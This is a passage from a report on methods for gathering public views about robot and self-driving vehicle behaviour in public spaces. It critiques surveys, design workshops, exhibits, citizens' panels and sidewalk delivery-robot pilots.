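The researchers suggest that people may think of the distant future when asked a general question, and of using the technology now when asked how comfortable they are. Whatever the reason, a company could truthfully report that 52% of the British public wanted the technology developed, and an opponent that 55% were uncomfortable sharing the road with it.

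Respondents agreed more about conduct. 86% said self-driving vehicles must follow the same rules as other road users, 77% wanted them to drive more cautiously than humans, and 66% rejected letting them drive closer to other vehicles because they react faster. Only 17% would allow them to break the formal rules in some situations. Yet in a part of the survey that about a fifth of respondents answered, 42% agreed that human drivers sometimes have to break the rules. A vehicle designed to do whatever people accept from human drivers would therefore break the rules more often than people want.

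Even a careful survey can contain flawed questions. In this survey, 72% agreed that if enough self-driving vehicles kept strictly to the rules, human drivers should have to do so too. The researchers warn that some people may have agreed only with the second half, that human drivers should obey the rules. Splitting such a statement into two questions avoids the problem.

### What the margin of error covers

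News reports on polls often give a margin of error. For a percentage from a simple random sample, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where *p* is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of people who answered. If researchers drew many random samples from the same population, about 95% of the results would fall within this distance of the true share. At 50%, the margin is about 6 percentage points for 250 people and about 3 for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many people.

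For the 42% of Londoners who opposed self-driving taxis, the formula gives a margin of 3 points, so the range is about 39% to 45%. Weighting the answers to match the population, as YouGov did, usually widens the range a little. For one role in the cart survey, with 57 people, the margin on a result near 50% is 13 points.

The margin-of-error formula covers only chance differences between the sample and the population, and assumes that everyone selected answers. Suppose 40% of a city supports delivery robots, but 3% of supporters and only 2% of everyone else respond to an open invitation. Among every 1,000 residents, 12 supporters and 12 others will answer, so the survey will show 50% support. Inviting ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error, but the survey would still show 50%. The Moral Machine drew more than two million people, which would give a margin below a tenth of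 a percentage point, but Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat its results as definitive, because the participants selected themselves.

The margin of error formula also doesn't account for people misunderstanding a question or for the effect of its wording. The Driverless Futures? survey had 4,860 respondents, which gives a margin of error of at most 1.4 percentage points. Yet 52% answered positively when asked about developing driverless technology, and 26% when asked about sharing the road with it.

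An organiser who can afford 1,000 respondents may learn more by giving two versions of an important question to 500 people each, chosen at random, than by asking everyone the same version. The margin of error for each half is about 4.4 percentage points instead of 3.1. If the halves differ by more than about 6 points, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the organiser should report both results with the exact wording of each question.

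## Running workshops and exhibits in which people design the behaviour

In participatory prototyping, people see a robot do what they asked for, so they can discover that they asked for the wrong thing and revise it. People who answer a survey never see this. Participants in most other design workshops sketch their ideas or draw storyboards and, as Carreno-Medrano and colleagues point out, rarely see a robot carry them out.

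### The Monash University workshops

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, most of them at Monash University in Melbourne, ran two workshops with 12 of the university's staff and published the results in 2020 and 2021. The participants worked in fields such as architecture, arts and criminology, and most had no experience of robots or programming. Everyone took part by video call because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each workshop lasted about two hours.

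The first workshop used only a simulated robot. Participants began by discussing what a robot is and which robots they had come across in public. The researchers then divided them at random into two groups. Each group picked a public place and designed behaviours for Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot common in such places.

The groups built these behaviours in RIZE (Robot Interface from Zero Expertise), a program in which everything the robot can do or detect is a block on the screen. To make Pepper greet visitors, for example, a group might connect a block that detects a face to blocks that make the robot wave and speak. Each participant had a list of the available actions, and each group had a "translator", a member of the research team who helped turn its ideas into blocks and answered questions about the robot. The groups could run a behaviour on the simulated Pepper straight away and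 change whatever they didn't like. At the end, they showed and explained their designs to each other.

Working with blocks makes people consider what the robot can do. Someone filling in a survey can write that a robot should notice when a visitor is upset, but in a workshop like this they have to look for a block that would do it, and can learn that Pepper estimates people's feelings from their facial expressions and can get them wrong.

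A month later, 11 of the 12 came back to work with a real Pepper over live video. They spent an hour revising one behaviour, watching Pepper run each new version. A simulator can't show how a robot responds to a person, so a researcher played the person Pepper was supposed to help.

### Designing for a lost child

One group had designed behaviours for Pepper in a shopping mall, where it would greet people, remind them to keep their distance from each other and dance when idle. The other had chosen a tourist attraction, where Pepper would clean the floor, give directions and take photographs. By coincidence, both groups had also designed a behaviour in which Pepper attended to a lost child, so the researchers used it in the session with the real robot.

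The idea looked much worse on video. Pepper went through its actions one after another, whatever the "child" said or did. Participants found its movements abrupt, aggressive and intrusive. They also began to ask what would happen in a real mall. How would a child know that Pepper was safe to talk to, when it wore no uniform? Might its actions disturb an autistic child? How would the robot determine whether it had handled the situation correctly, and who would be responsible if it hadn't?

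The mall group quickly decided that neither Pepper nor any other robot should handle a lost child, because the job takes too much judgement. They gave Pepper the simpler task of directing lost adults, and made it wait for people to approach it. The tourist group kept the lost-child task but added pauses between Pepper's actions and had it announce what it would do next. They also tried to improve its decisions so that it could handle both a child who walked up to it and one it detected itself.

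The mall group had said whether a robot should be allowed to do one particular task, rather than whether the robot should be allowed at all. The tourist group had said how a robot should behave. A designer could use both answers. Even if a mall never assigns its robot to find lost children, a lost child may still ask it for help. The robot could then speak slowly, say what it is about to do and call a member of staff.

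A survey would probably have missed this change of mind. Both groups had proposed the task themselves, so a month earlier they would presumably have ticked "yes" if asked whether a robot should help lost children.

### Why participants lost trust in the robot

Participants rated Pepper before and after the session with the real robot. Their ratings fell significantly for trust, reliability and expected success (how likely they thought Pepper was to carry out a behaviour and achieve its purpose). Ratings of likeability and perceived intelligence also appeared to fall for most people, but not significantly.

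The researchers used a sign test, which counts how many people's ratings went up or down, not by how much. With only 11 people, a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if at most one person moved in the opposite direction from the rest. So at most one participant could have trusted Pepper more afterwards. But the test could easily miss a real fall in likeability. If nine people had liked Pepper less and two had liked it more, the p-value would have been 0.065, which is not significant.

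To find out what caused the change, the researchers sorted the comments in which participants gave their opinions of Pepper or explained their revisions.

| Reason | Share of comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the setting | About 50% | Looking after a lost child takes judgement that a robot lacks |
| Limits of the behaviour | 24% | Pepper follows one script, whatever the child does |
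| Risk | 15% | A sudden movement could hurt someone |
| Tools, including technical failures | 11% | The software has no blocks for a more complex conversation |

The evidence does not fully support Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' conclusion that context affects people's perceptions far more than the robot's functions do. All the comments came from a session about a lost child, an especially delicate task for a mall robot. If both groups had chosen floor cleaning, the complexity of the setting would probably have come up less. The categories also overlap. For example, a complaint that Pepper can't tell whether a child is frightened is about both the setting and the robot. And the percentages are shares of comments, so talkative participants counted for more than quiet ones.

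Two people sorted the comments, with a kappa of 0.64. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If both had used the four categories in the proportions shown in the table, they would have agreed on about 34% of comments by chance, and a kappa of 0.64 would mean they actually agreed on about 76%.

But both of them had been translators in the workshops. They had helped to build the behaviours that participants were now criticising, so they might have blamed the setting for a problem that an outsider would have blamed on the tools or the translators' help. Their agreement can't rule this out, because they had the same involvement. An organiser could avoid this by giving the transcripts to someone who wasn't there.

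The study also had no control group. Participants spent an hour discussing what might go wrong with a lost child, which could have lowered their ratings even if they had never seen the real Pepper. A second set of groups that revised the same behaviour in simulation would have shown how much the real robot added. With only two groups, it is unclear why one withdrew the task and the other kept it. The reason could have been the place they had chosen, the people in the group or the translator.

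Watching by video probably affected people's responses too, though it is hard to say in which direction. A robot that seems abrupt on a laptop screen might be frightening at arm's length, or might seem harmless once people see in person how slowly it moves. A member of the research team played the "child" and is unlikely to have behaved like a frightened four-year-old.

The ratings are therefore weak evidence about the public. The faults that participants found are much more useful, since even small groups can find common faults fairly reliably. If one person in ten would notice a fault, 12 people chosen at random have a 72% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). If only one person in a hundred would notice it, the chance is 11%. To find rare faults, organisers need to invite the people most likely to notice them, as Han and colleagues did.

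### Later workshops and tools

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues planned to shorten the format, try other types of robot and hold workshops with the robot in the room. They don't seem to have published a larger repeat of the study. The Monash researchers have worked on related questions instead. According to Monash University's *Robots in Public Space*, they planned to release mobile robots on campus and study how people there made sense of them. INCLEAN's *New research to explore policy design to manage growing presence of robots* reports that a later project was to bring researchers, citizens and policy designers together in design workshops. As part of this work, Sumartojo, Grocott and Brandalise presented a workshop for policy practitioners in March 2025 (*Creative Methods for Anticipatory Policymaking*).

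*Failing forward* (Tian, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at two earlier meetings described problems outside the laboratory, including crowds swarming a robot, overloaded operators and conflicts between the organisations involved. Major breakdowns often had more to do with people, including bystanders and the researchers' own colleagues, than with the robot. A workshop in which one cooperative researcher plays the public won't uncover most of these problems.

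The tools used in these workshops have changed more than the format. *Robo-Blocks* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to help translate a beginner's ideas into a robot program. With the model's help, the beginner first writes a story about a robot, deciding on the characters, place, time, actions, events, ending and emotions. The model turns the story into goals, such as having Misty, a social robot, greet the user, and suggests which blocks to use for each. The beginner then assembles the blocks, tries the program in simulation and runs it on the real robot. The researchers chose not to let the model write the whole program because they wanted people to see and change every step.

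A tool like this could let an organiser run many more workshops, since each group would no longer need its own expert. But it also makes it harder to tell whose idea a behaviour was. If the model suggests that the robot should ask how someone is feeling and the participant agrees, the participant has judged the behaviour but didn't propose it. A human translator can influence people in the same way. An organiser can limit the problem by asking participants to write down their idea before they get any help and keeping a record of every suggestion.

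Sato and colleagues designed their tool for companion robots, such as one that encourages a student to keep studying. In a story about a companion, the main character usually wants the robot there. To use the tool for a sidewalk robot, an organiser would have to ask for a story about someone who only wants to get past it.

Workshops can also last much longer than they did at Monash. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), participants spent 14 weeks developing healthcare robots from abstract concepts into detailed prototypes. They had lessons on how robots move and sense their surroundings, including a demonstration of an interface with barcode scanning and a choice of languages. Such lessons can help people make more realistic proposals. But few commuters would spend 14 weeks in a workshop about a robot they only walk past, and those who did would no longer be new to robots.

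### The Karlsruhe exhibit

An exhibit takes much less effort to take part in than a workshop. For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) set up four posters at a five-day public event in central Karlsruhe, Germany. Each poster described a dilemma, showed an AI-generated picture of it and offered two things the robot could do. Two posters featured Pepper, and the other two featured NAO, a humanoid robot less than 60 centimetres tall.

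| Dilemma | Robot | Blue option | Orange option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road at rush hour, and the parents are busy | Pepper | Stop the child immediately | Inform the parents |
| An elderly woman struggles to find change at a checkout with a long queue | Pepper | Help her pay | Ask other customers to help |
| Two children start fighting at school, with no staff in sight | NAO | Separate them immediately | Call a teacher |
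| A young woman and an elderly man both need urgent care in a pandemic, and resources are scarce | NAO | Decide quickly for the nursing staff | Wait for a doctor |

Visitors picked an option, wrote its possible consequences on a sticky note of the same colour, and put the note on a board beside the poster. No researcher supervised them. They could answer as many dilemmas as they liked, talk them over with friends or family, and leave whenever they wanted.

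Visitors left 65 notes, about 16 per dilemma. Mital and colleagues couldn't count the choices because visitors hadn't used the colours consistently. Many had also written general reflections or questions instead of the consequences they were asked for. The researchers therefore looked for themes in the notes.

When the child ran into the road, many visitors wanted the robot to act at once. They were more hesitant about the school fight, suggesting that the robot should watch, give a verbal warning or fetch an adult. In the hospital, some wanted the robot to try to save both patients, while others said that only people should make such decisions. A few suggested choosing between the patients by their role in the family or contribution to society, for example. Some visitors worried that relying on robots would make people lazy, and others welcomed help for people who were disabled or overburdened.

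Some of these answers weren't options on the posters. The hospital poster, for instance, didn't offer saving both patients. Visitors could reject the choice in a way that users of the Moral Machine website could not. Their notes would help survey writers see which options were missing.

The notes can't show how common any view was. The researchers don't know how many people took part, since one visitor could have written several notes and a family could have shared one. They collected no information on age or background, so they can't compare groups, and they couldn't ask anyone what an unclear note meant. Visitors also didn't distinguish between Pepper and NAO in their notes, although the researchers had included two robots to see whether they would.

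Mital and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to let a robot step in depends on how dangerous the situation is and how well they think the robot can interpret it. This is plausible, and the mall group at Monash had similar doubts about a robot's judgement. But the road and the school differed in too many ways to test the idea. A better test would keep the school and the robot the same and change only whether the children are clearly fighting or might be playing.

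The posters also didn't explain what the robots could do. A robot of NAO's size could hardly separate two fighting children, and Pepper, which rolls more slowly than an adult walks, would be unlikely to catch a child running into the road. A visitor who chose to have Pepper stop the child may simply have wanted somebody to save the child. Visitors in Karlsruhe had only a picture, whereas participants at Monash found out what Pepper was like and could change their design.

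### Exhibits with a real robot

An exhibit can produce answers that researchers can count. For *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), researchers repeated an online survey at the Deutsches Museum, a science museum in Munich, using a real robot controlled by a hidden operator. Visitors watched the robot give a signal, then used the online polling tool Mentimeter to say what they thought it meant. Such an exhibit needs far more staff than posters do, and the visitors only judged signals that the researchers had designed. The museum's visitors also tend to be very interested in technology.

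In Karlsruhe, a simpler change might have been enough. Visitors could have voted by dropping a token into one of three boxes, including one for "neither", before writing a note. The totals still wouldn't have represented the city, but the researchers would have had a count even if people used the wrong colour of note.

*Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (Park, Van de Zande and colleagues, 2026) describes an exhibit in a US shopping mall that reached far more people. In the summer of 2025, visitors could drive Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, around a small obstacle course. The exhibit drew 10,943 visitors in ten weeks, and the researchers analysed answers from 753 who drove the robot, about 7% of the total. The median drive lasted three and a half minutes.

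After driving Spot, people said they would feel more comfortable encountering a robot in each of the five places the researchers asked about. The average gain on a five-point scale ranged from 0.19 for an office to 0.46 for an outdoor or disaster area. But at Monash, contact with a real robot lowered people's ratings.

The results don't necessarily conflict. Park and colleagues asked about comfort, whereas the ratings that fell significantly at Monash concerned whether Pepper was trustworthy and would succeed. A person can feel at ease near a robot and still not trust it with a lost child. Visitors to the mall also saw a finished product that steps over low obstacles by itself, while the Monash participants watched Pepper run beginners' rough drafts. The mall visitors were also in control of the robot, unlike bystanders.

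Park and colleagues asked visitors what tasks they would want the robot to do, and domestic jobs such as cleaning came up consistently. To keep the queue moving, they limited each visit to 15 minutes and each questionnaire to fewer than eight items, and they held no interviews. They learned which jobs people would give a robot, but little about how it should do them.

### Choosing between a workshop and an exhibit

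The table compares the Monash workshops with the unsupervised exhibit in Karlsruhe.

| | Workshop | Unsupervised exhibit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One translator for each group of about six, and someone to play the person the robot meets | Nobody at the posters, but people to make them and sort the notes |
| Time | About four hours per participant, over two sessions | As long as each visitor likes, over five days |
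| Reach | 12 people | An unknown number of people, who left 65 notes |
| Depth | People see their idea run, change it and explain why | People write a note, and nobody can ask what they meant |
| Usable output | Robot behaviours that run, with a list of faults and reasons | Reasons, worries and missing options, but no count of choices |

Workshops are expensive to expand. Reaching 120 people in the Monash format would take 20 groups of six, about 80 hours of translators' time and a robot for every group. An exhibit can stay open for another week at little cost and collect more notes, but its main weakness would remain that nobody knows who wrote the notes or what the writers thought the robot could do.

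The two formats work well in sequence. A station planning to use cleaning robots could first put up a board where passengers leave notes about when a robot would be most in their way. If several passengers mention the rush for a departing train, a workshop group could program the robot to pull over when a crowd approaches, then test whether it stops somewhere inconvenient, such as in front of the ticket machines.

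A station that can afford a workshop or an exhibit, but not both, should choose the workshop if it already has robots and wants to improve how they behave. If it doesn't yet know what passengers might object to, the exhibit is the better choice, provided staff don't treat the number of complaints as a vote.

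## Running deliberative panels on robots

A workshop group can work out how a cleaning robot should pull over for a crowd, but it is less suited to deciding whether a city should allow delivery robots at all. That decision trades some residents' convenience against other people's space, and a dozen volunteers have no particular right to make it for everyone. For decisions like this, some governments convene a panel called a mini-public. An early version was the "planning cell", which Peter Dienel invented in Germany in the 1970s, according to *Citizen Deliberation in Germany*. Organisers now also call these panels citizens' juries or citizens' assemblies.

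### The steps of a mini-public

The *FAQ* of Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more public participation, lists four features that all mini-publics share: random selection, a political topic, discussion in small groups, and a result such as a set of recommendations. A full procedure has a few more steps. The table applies them to a city that must decide whether to renew a delivery company's robot permit.

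| Step | What happens | What it is meant to correct in an ordinary poll |
|---|---|---|
| Question tied to a decision | The city asks whether to renew the permit, and on what conditions | Respondents rarely know what their answer could change |
| Selection by lot | Organisers write to random addresses and draw a varied group from those who reply | Open polls attract people with strong views |
| Balanced evidence | Speakers who disagree explain what the robots do and whom they affect | People answer from films, news or guesswork |
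| Questioning of experts | Members ask whatever they still want to know | Respondents can't ask what a question means |
| Small-group discussion | A courier, a parent and a wheelchair user compare experiences | Everyone answers alone, from one point of view |
| Recommendations | Members write proposals, give reasons and vote | Respondents can only judge options that someone else wrote |
| Official reply | The city promises to answer each proposal | Officials can quote the polls they like and ignore the others |

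DemocracyNext's *Vilnius citizens assembly recommendations report* describes how members were selected for an assembly on transport in Vilnius, Lithuania. In August 2025, 13,000 letters invited residents at random addresses to register. Organisers then drew 54 people to mirror the city's population. Of these, 43 agreed to take part and 39 did, meeting seven times for a total of 45 hours. Although the members were chosen by lottery, they were all people willing to give up 45 hours.

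A lottery of home addresses can also miss many of the people who meet robots in a business district, such as commuters, couriers and street cleaners who live elsewhere. An organiser could reserve some panel places for them and draw their names through employers or at station entrances.

The order of the steps matters too. *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) describes a one-day jury of 12 people on how organisations should handle personal data. The jurors discussed the question and drafted criteria, then heard a 20-minute expert talk, asked questions for 15 minutes and wrote a second draft. Comparing the drafts shows what changed after the talk. A jury on robots could likewise draft rules for robots on the sidewalk before hearing from an engineer.

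Discussion can leave people more or less sure of their views. In one of nine British pilot projects described in the RSA's *Rethinking Public Dialogue* (2025), 200 people discussed income inequality online, with an AI moderator, for 75 to 165 minutes. Longer discussions changed opinions more and left people more uncertain. In the workshops of the Great Self-Driving Exploration, by contrast, far fewer people were unsure at the end. An organiser should therefore let members record that they are undecided, and not treat indecision as a sign that the panel failed.

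### The REELER panels

REELER, an EU-funded research project on ethics in robot design, held three panels between 2017 and 2019. At each, people whom robots might affect heard experts argue for and against using robots in one field, discussed the arguments, and suggested improvements. Robot developers also took part. REELER's *Mini-publics* describes how the organisers found participants.

| Panel | Recruitment | Turnout |
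|---|---|---|
| Health care, Cambridge, 2017 | Open invitation to anyone interested | About two dozen |
| Work, Copenhagen, 2018 | Mostly by personal invitation | More than 100 |
| Agriculture, Hohenheim, 2019 | Directly targeted international students of agriculture | About 30 |

None of these panels chose its participants by lottery, so they were mini-publics only in a loose sense. In Cambridge, only two dozen people came despite considerable effort to attract all kinds of citizens. In Copenhagen, experts were easy to recruit but workers were not, although some shop-floor workers and union representatives accepted special invitations. In Hohenheim, only a limited number of students came, even though the event was at their university.

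REELER concluded that citizens were very hard to engage on robots, and found this surprising given how much robots may affect their future. Part of the reason may be that the project couldn't pay participants. The topics were also broad, and people may be more willing to give up a Saturday to discuss a proposal to run 50 robots past their front door than to discuss "robots in health care".

REELER nevertheless considered all three panels successful. In Cambridge, both citizens and robot makers changed their minds about robots and each other. In Copenhagen, many participants later said they had learned about robots and the lives of the people who would work with them. In Hohenheim, students from outside Europe questioned things the robot makers had taken for granted. These are the organisers' own impressions, and their summary doesn't record how many people changed their minds or in which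 direction.

Another panel, held in Aarhus, Denmark, in November 2018, tracked opinions better. It discussed job interviews in which the applicant speaks through a robot, so that the interviewer can't judge the applicant's age or appearance. Mathiasen and Vestergaard (2020) explain in *Mini-public som metodisk eksperiment i studier af fremtidsteknologier og sociale robotter* that participants watched a live demonstration, then alternated between expert talks, table discussions and online votes. Each person voted under a personal code, so the researchers could follow individual changes of mind without knowing anyone's name.

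All four panels were about robots in a particular job or industry. None focused on how a robot should behave towards people who happen to be in its way.

### The British dialogue on self-driving vehicles

The best-documented panel on machines in public places was about self-driving vehicles. Britain's transport department and Sciencewise, a government-backed programme for public dialogue on science, held 15 workshops in five places between October and December 2018. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) reports that 158 people completed at least two of the three workshops in their area. Recruiters selected people by quota rather than by lottery, and described the topic only as "the future of transport" to avoid attracting enthusiasts.

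The three workshops took up an evening, a full day and a half-day:

- In the first, participants listed advantages, disadvantages and questions.
- In the second, they questioned specialists and considered three possible futures. Each person chose five concerns from a list of 33, such as affordability or feeling in control, and judged whether each future would be better or worse than the present in those respects.
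- In the third, they checked the organisers' emerging findings and wrote principles for introducing the vehicles.

In three of the five places, some participants also tried a self-driving pod, a highly automated car or a simulator. A pod that moved at ten miles an hour made the technology seem less advanced than they had assumed.

Most participants were positive about the vehicles, but only under certain conditions. They wanted proof that the vehicles were safe and secure, benefits shared by everyone, and a good outcome for society and jobs. They also wanted control over their own travel, clear rules on who is responsible when something goes wrong, and new bodies to oversee the industry. Most didn't think it was enough for the vehicles to be safer than human drivers on average.

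These conditions are useful to a government writing regulations, but they hardly cover conduct, and they don't amount to permission. Many participants thought automation would come whatever the public wanted and asked only to influence how it happened, so some of their approval may have been resignation. If the city can still reject sidewalk robots, organizers should tell the panel so at the start.

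### What the dialogue changed

Independent evaluators from 3KQ followed the project and reported in the Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019) that the results had fed into a draft strategy at the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit responsible for the technology. The strategy's goals were unlikely to change much, and the dialogue mainly affected its wording and the centre's plans for communicating with the public. The centre also used the findings to support making safety and security a central part of future budgets. Some other organisations said the dialogue had told them little that was new.

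The evaluators thought the dialogue could have had more influence. The centre's head chaired the dialogue's oversight group and the centre's staff attended most workshops, but a different team in the transport department ran the project. The company that designed the workshops had no continuous direct contact with the policy makers who would use the results, and vehicle sharing became a priority late in the design. The evaluators recommended a meeting at the start to establish which decisions were coming up and what officials didn't yet know.

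They finished their report about eight months after the last workshop, too early to see any slower effects. Even so, the dialogue seems to have had a modest influence. Participants might have expected more, because the head of the centre guaranteed in McCool's foreword that their views would influence the design and development of the technology.

### Panels since 2024

English-language searches found no mini-public from 2024 to 2026 on how robots or automated vehicles should behave in public places. One may exist in another language, but such panels seem to be rare. UKERC's *Investigating Public Views on (Shared) Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a British study that included hypothetical choices between trips, which is closer to a survey than to a mini-public.

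Recent panels have covered streets and AI separately. *Seven goals for better mobility in Cologne* (Ehrchen, 2025) reports that 55 randomly selected residents developed goals for neighbourhood streets and squares. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland. According to the Centre for Deliberative Democracy and Global Governance, 24 people in Canberra held discussions with a Pepper robot as a fellow participant, but they discussed the role of robots in democracy, not their behaviour in shared spaces.

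A city that is already planning a citizens' assembly about its streets could add a day on delivery robots. Members would know the streets well and have practice discussing them, so the organisers would mainly need to add evidence about the robots.

### Who controls the evidence

Critics object that organisers choose the speakers and the questions, so they can steer a panel towards the answer they want. Kennedy and colleagues argue that no expert or facilitator is neutral, and they include themselves because two of them were the experts at their own jury. They cite a British project on AI decisions in which speakers stressed how accurate the systems were. The regulator that ran the project acknowledged that this may have led jurors to trust the systems and to undervalue explanations of the systems' decisions.

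The British vehicle dialogue had similar problems. Because it was about "connected and automated vehicles", participants assumed that the vehicles needed a constant data connection and worried about what would happen if the network failed. McCool notes that nobody confirmed or challenged this assumption. The evaluators also saw specialists draw discussions towards their own interests, but doubted that this had affected the overall findings.

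In feedback forms, 94% to 95% of participants called the information balanced. This is weak evidence, because people new to a subject can't easily tell what the organisers left out. An oversight group that includes opponents offers better protection against omissions. The vehicle dialogue's group included car makers, a software company, and charities for older people, road safety, and walking and cycling, and it commented on the materials in advance.

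Panel members can also depart from the organisers' agenda. The organisers had given lower priority to a question about the government's role to make time for vehicle sharing, yet participants still called for a new regulator. Survey respondents have far less chance to do this. The objection is a good reason to publish the materials and let critics choose some of the speakers, but a poor reason to prefer a poll. An organiser with enough money could run two panels with different speakers and see whether they reach the same recommendations.

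### Confident speakers

Discussion can favour people who are used to speaking in meetings. Between 95% and 97% of participants in the vehicle dialogue said they felt able to contribute, but a person can speak and still have no effect on what the group writes. The evaluators thought facilitators generally drew out the quieter participants, but should have taken more care towards the end, when people were tired and were writing the principles that officials would read.

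Recording each participant's view makes it possible to check whether the discussion reflected what the group thought. Participants in the vehicle dialogue voted on keypads after each workshop, and their votes were more positive than the discussions. A report based only on the discussions would therefore have made them sound more negative than they were. McCool suggests that people felt more strongly about voicing their concerns than their hopes. A robot panel should take a private vote on each recommendation and publish the result beside the text, so that readers can see whether a proposal had broad support or one persuasive advocate.

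### Small groups and the right to decide

A small panel can easily differ from the public by chance. Suppose 60% of a city opposes delivery robots. Even if its members were drawn at random and none changed their mind, a jury of 12 would have a majority in favour about 16% of the time and would split evenly another 18% of the time. A panel of 39, the size of the Vilnius assembly, would have a majority in favour about 10% of the time.

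Defenders of mini-publics reply that a panel doesn't need a mandate of its own because it only advises elected politicians, who make the decisions. This is convincing as long as politicians treat the recommendations as advice, but not if a council presents a narrow vote among 12 people as the will of the city.

A city can also include the panel's main recommendations in a large survey, with the strongest arguments on each side. If the public disagrees with the panel, the panel members may have learned something that most people don't know, or the organisers may have steered them. The council would then need to look at the evidence the panel heard.

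Bigger panels reduce the effect of chance but cost more. Participants in the vehicle dialogue could earn £300 each, £200 of it only after the third workshop. For 158 people, that is up to about £47,000 before paying for staff, rooms or vehicles. But the payments probably helped keep people coming, as 152 filled in feedback forms at the first workshop and 152 at the last.

### Making officials respond

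Officials can ignore a panel's recommendations. In Râmnicu Vâlcea, Romania, 20 randomly selected citizens made 24 recommendations on buses, cycling and walking, and politicians promised to address every one, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Twenty people and the question of who the street belongs to*. Politicians can still disagree after making such a promise, but if the city has to reply to each point, residents can see which proposals it rejected and why. REELER's panels had no comparable promise. They were research events and weren't tied to a particular public decision.

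A panel that meets once also can't check what happens afterwards. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, proposes a permanent panel called a "deliberative cell". Each cell would have 12 to 18 members, most selected at random to reflect the population, with a few places for groups with a particular stake. It would meet every three months, with extra meetings after a cluster of complaints or a major change. Members would receive pay, childcare and translation. City staff would advise but not vote.

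The cell would keep a public register of the values at stake, including those people disagree on, and could recommend that the city pause, change or shut down a system. A council committee would still authorise high-impact systems, and an independent office would hear appeals.

The proposal is about AI systems that score, map or generate images of public space, not about robots, and it has not been tested. Mushkani supports it partly with small studies in Montreal, in which discussion brought residents' judgements of streets closer together on some criteria but left disagreements on others.

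The idea could suit robots well, because many of their problems appear only after they arrive. A cell could review each quarter's complaints and near-collisions, and recommend pausing the robots if they kept blocking the same curb ramp. But after a year, its members would know far more about robots than the people who pass one in the street. Mushkani proposes rotation and term limits mainly to stop organised interests from taking control of the cell. In a cell on robots, rotation would also bring in new members who have never met one.

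## Learning from pilots on real streets

A standing panel can review complaints and near-collisions only if somebody records them. Recording usually starts with a pilot, in which a city lets a few robots operate on real streets for a limited time. People react to a robot in front of them, so a pilot avoids much of the guesswork in surveys. But passersby are not a selected sample, and most of them give no feedback.

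### How a pilot collects public input

| Channel | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Researchers sit or stand along the route and note what people and robots do | Why people did it |
| Intercept interview | A researcher stops someone near the robot and asks a few questions | People in a hurry, and people who dislike the robot too much to discuss it |
| Walk-along | Researchers accompany a robot through its working day and talk to people it meets | Streets where the robots don't go |
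| Incident reports | Residents phone the city, and the operator logs crashes and damage | Problems that nobody thinks worth reporting |
| Feedback channel | People scan a code, vote on a board or use a kiosk | Anyone who doesn't notice it or can't stop |

People may ignore a feedback channel, even if it is cheap to set up. In Pittsburgh's 2021 pilot, each robot had a QR code on top that led to a city web page about the project. To scan it, a person had to stand over the robot while it wasn't moving. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, observed the robots for 25 hours and saw nobody use the code.

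Students at Carnegie Mellon University tried some alternatives the following spring. Carrington, Forlizzi and colleagues (2022) report in *Developing Data Collection Systems to Support Community-Driven Integrated Mobility Services* that people wouldn't scan a code to answer a survey and preferred a physical method, such as putting a sticker under an emoji. In cold weather, people in a park used a board because they didn't want to take off their gloves to use a phone. The students also built a mock robot with a flag that people could slap to answer a question. People would touch the flag but not the robot's body.

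These were quick tests, some of them on other students. When the students running them asked people to imagine what could go wrong with a delivery robot, those people often didn't think of accessibility until someone prompted them. A city running a pilot therefore can't assume that a lack of comments about wheelchair access means there is no problem.

### The Kiwibot pilots in four US communities

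The start-up Kiwibot ran the Pittsburgh pilot and three others, in Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County, with money from the Knight Foundation, a US grant-maker. Carey (2022), in *Pilot results*, puts the grant at $5.25 million. All four communities had long welcomed self-driving vehicle companies, according to Streetsblog SF's *Pedestrian Delivery Robots Have a Lot of the Same Challenges as Pedestrians* (2022), so they may have been friendlier to robots than most places. The programme was supposed to put residents at the centre of such trials. It also had a commercial aim, which in Detroit was to increase local businesses' sales using up to five supervised robots (State of Michigan, *Lt. Governor Gilchrist Announces Detroit Chosen for Pilot Program*, 2021).

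Before the robots arrived in Pittsburgh, many residents asked officials about the safety of disabled pedestrians and about who would be liable for accidents (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2021). Since state law classed the robots as pedestrians, one resident asked whether pushing one could count as assault. Officials couldn't answer some of the questions definitively. During the pilot, the city held ten outreach events, including sessions at farmers' markets.

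In San José, planning students surveyed 82 pedestrians and interviewed 26 residents and 13 representatives of community organisations. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that interviewees wanted robots to leave a clear path for disabled people and wanted the city to set rules for the robots' cameras. Some wanted job training for workers whom robots might replace. Others pointed out that neighbourhoods with poor sidewalks might never get the service. San José had already banned the robots from recording anything during the pilot, but the people worried about cameras probably didn't know about the ban.

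Pittsburgh residents placed only nine delivery orders in six months, although they could choose from a library, a pharmacy and a food truck. Kiwibot therefore ran 1,400 simulated deliveries with no cargo so that more pedestrians would encounter the robots. Cracked, missing or obstructed sidewalks kept the robots out of much of one neighbourhood.

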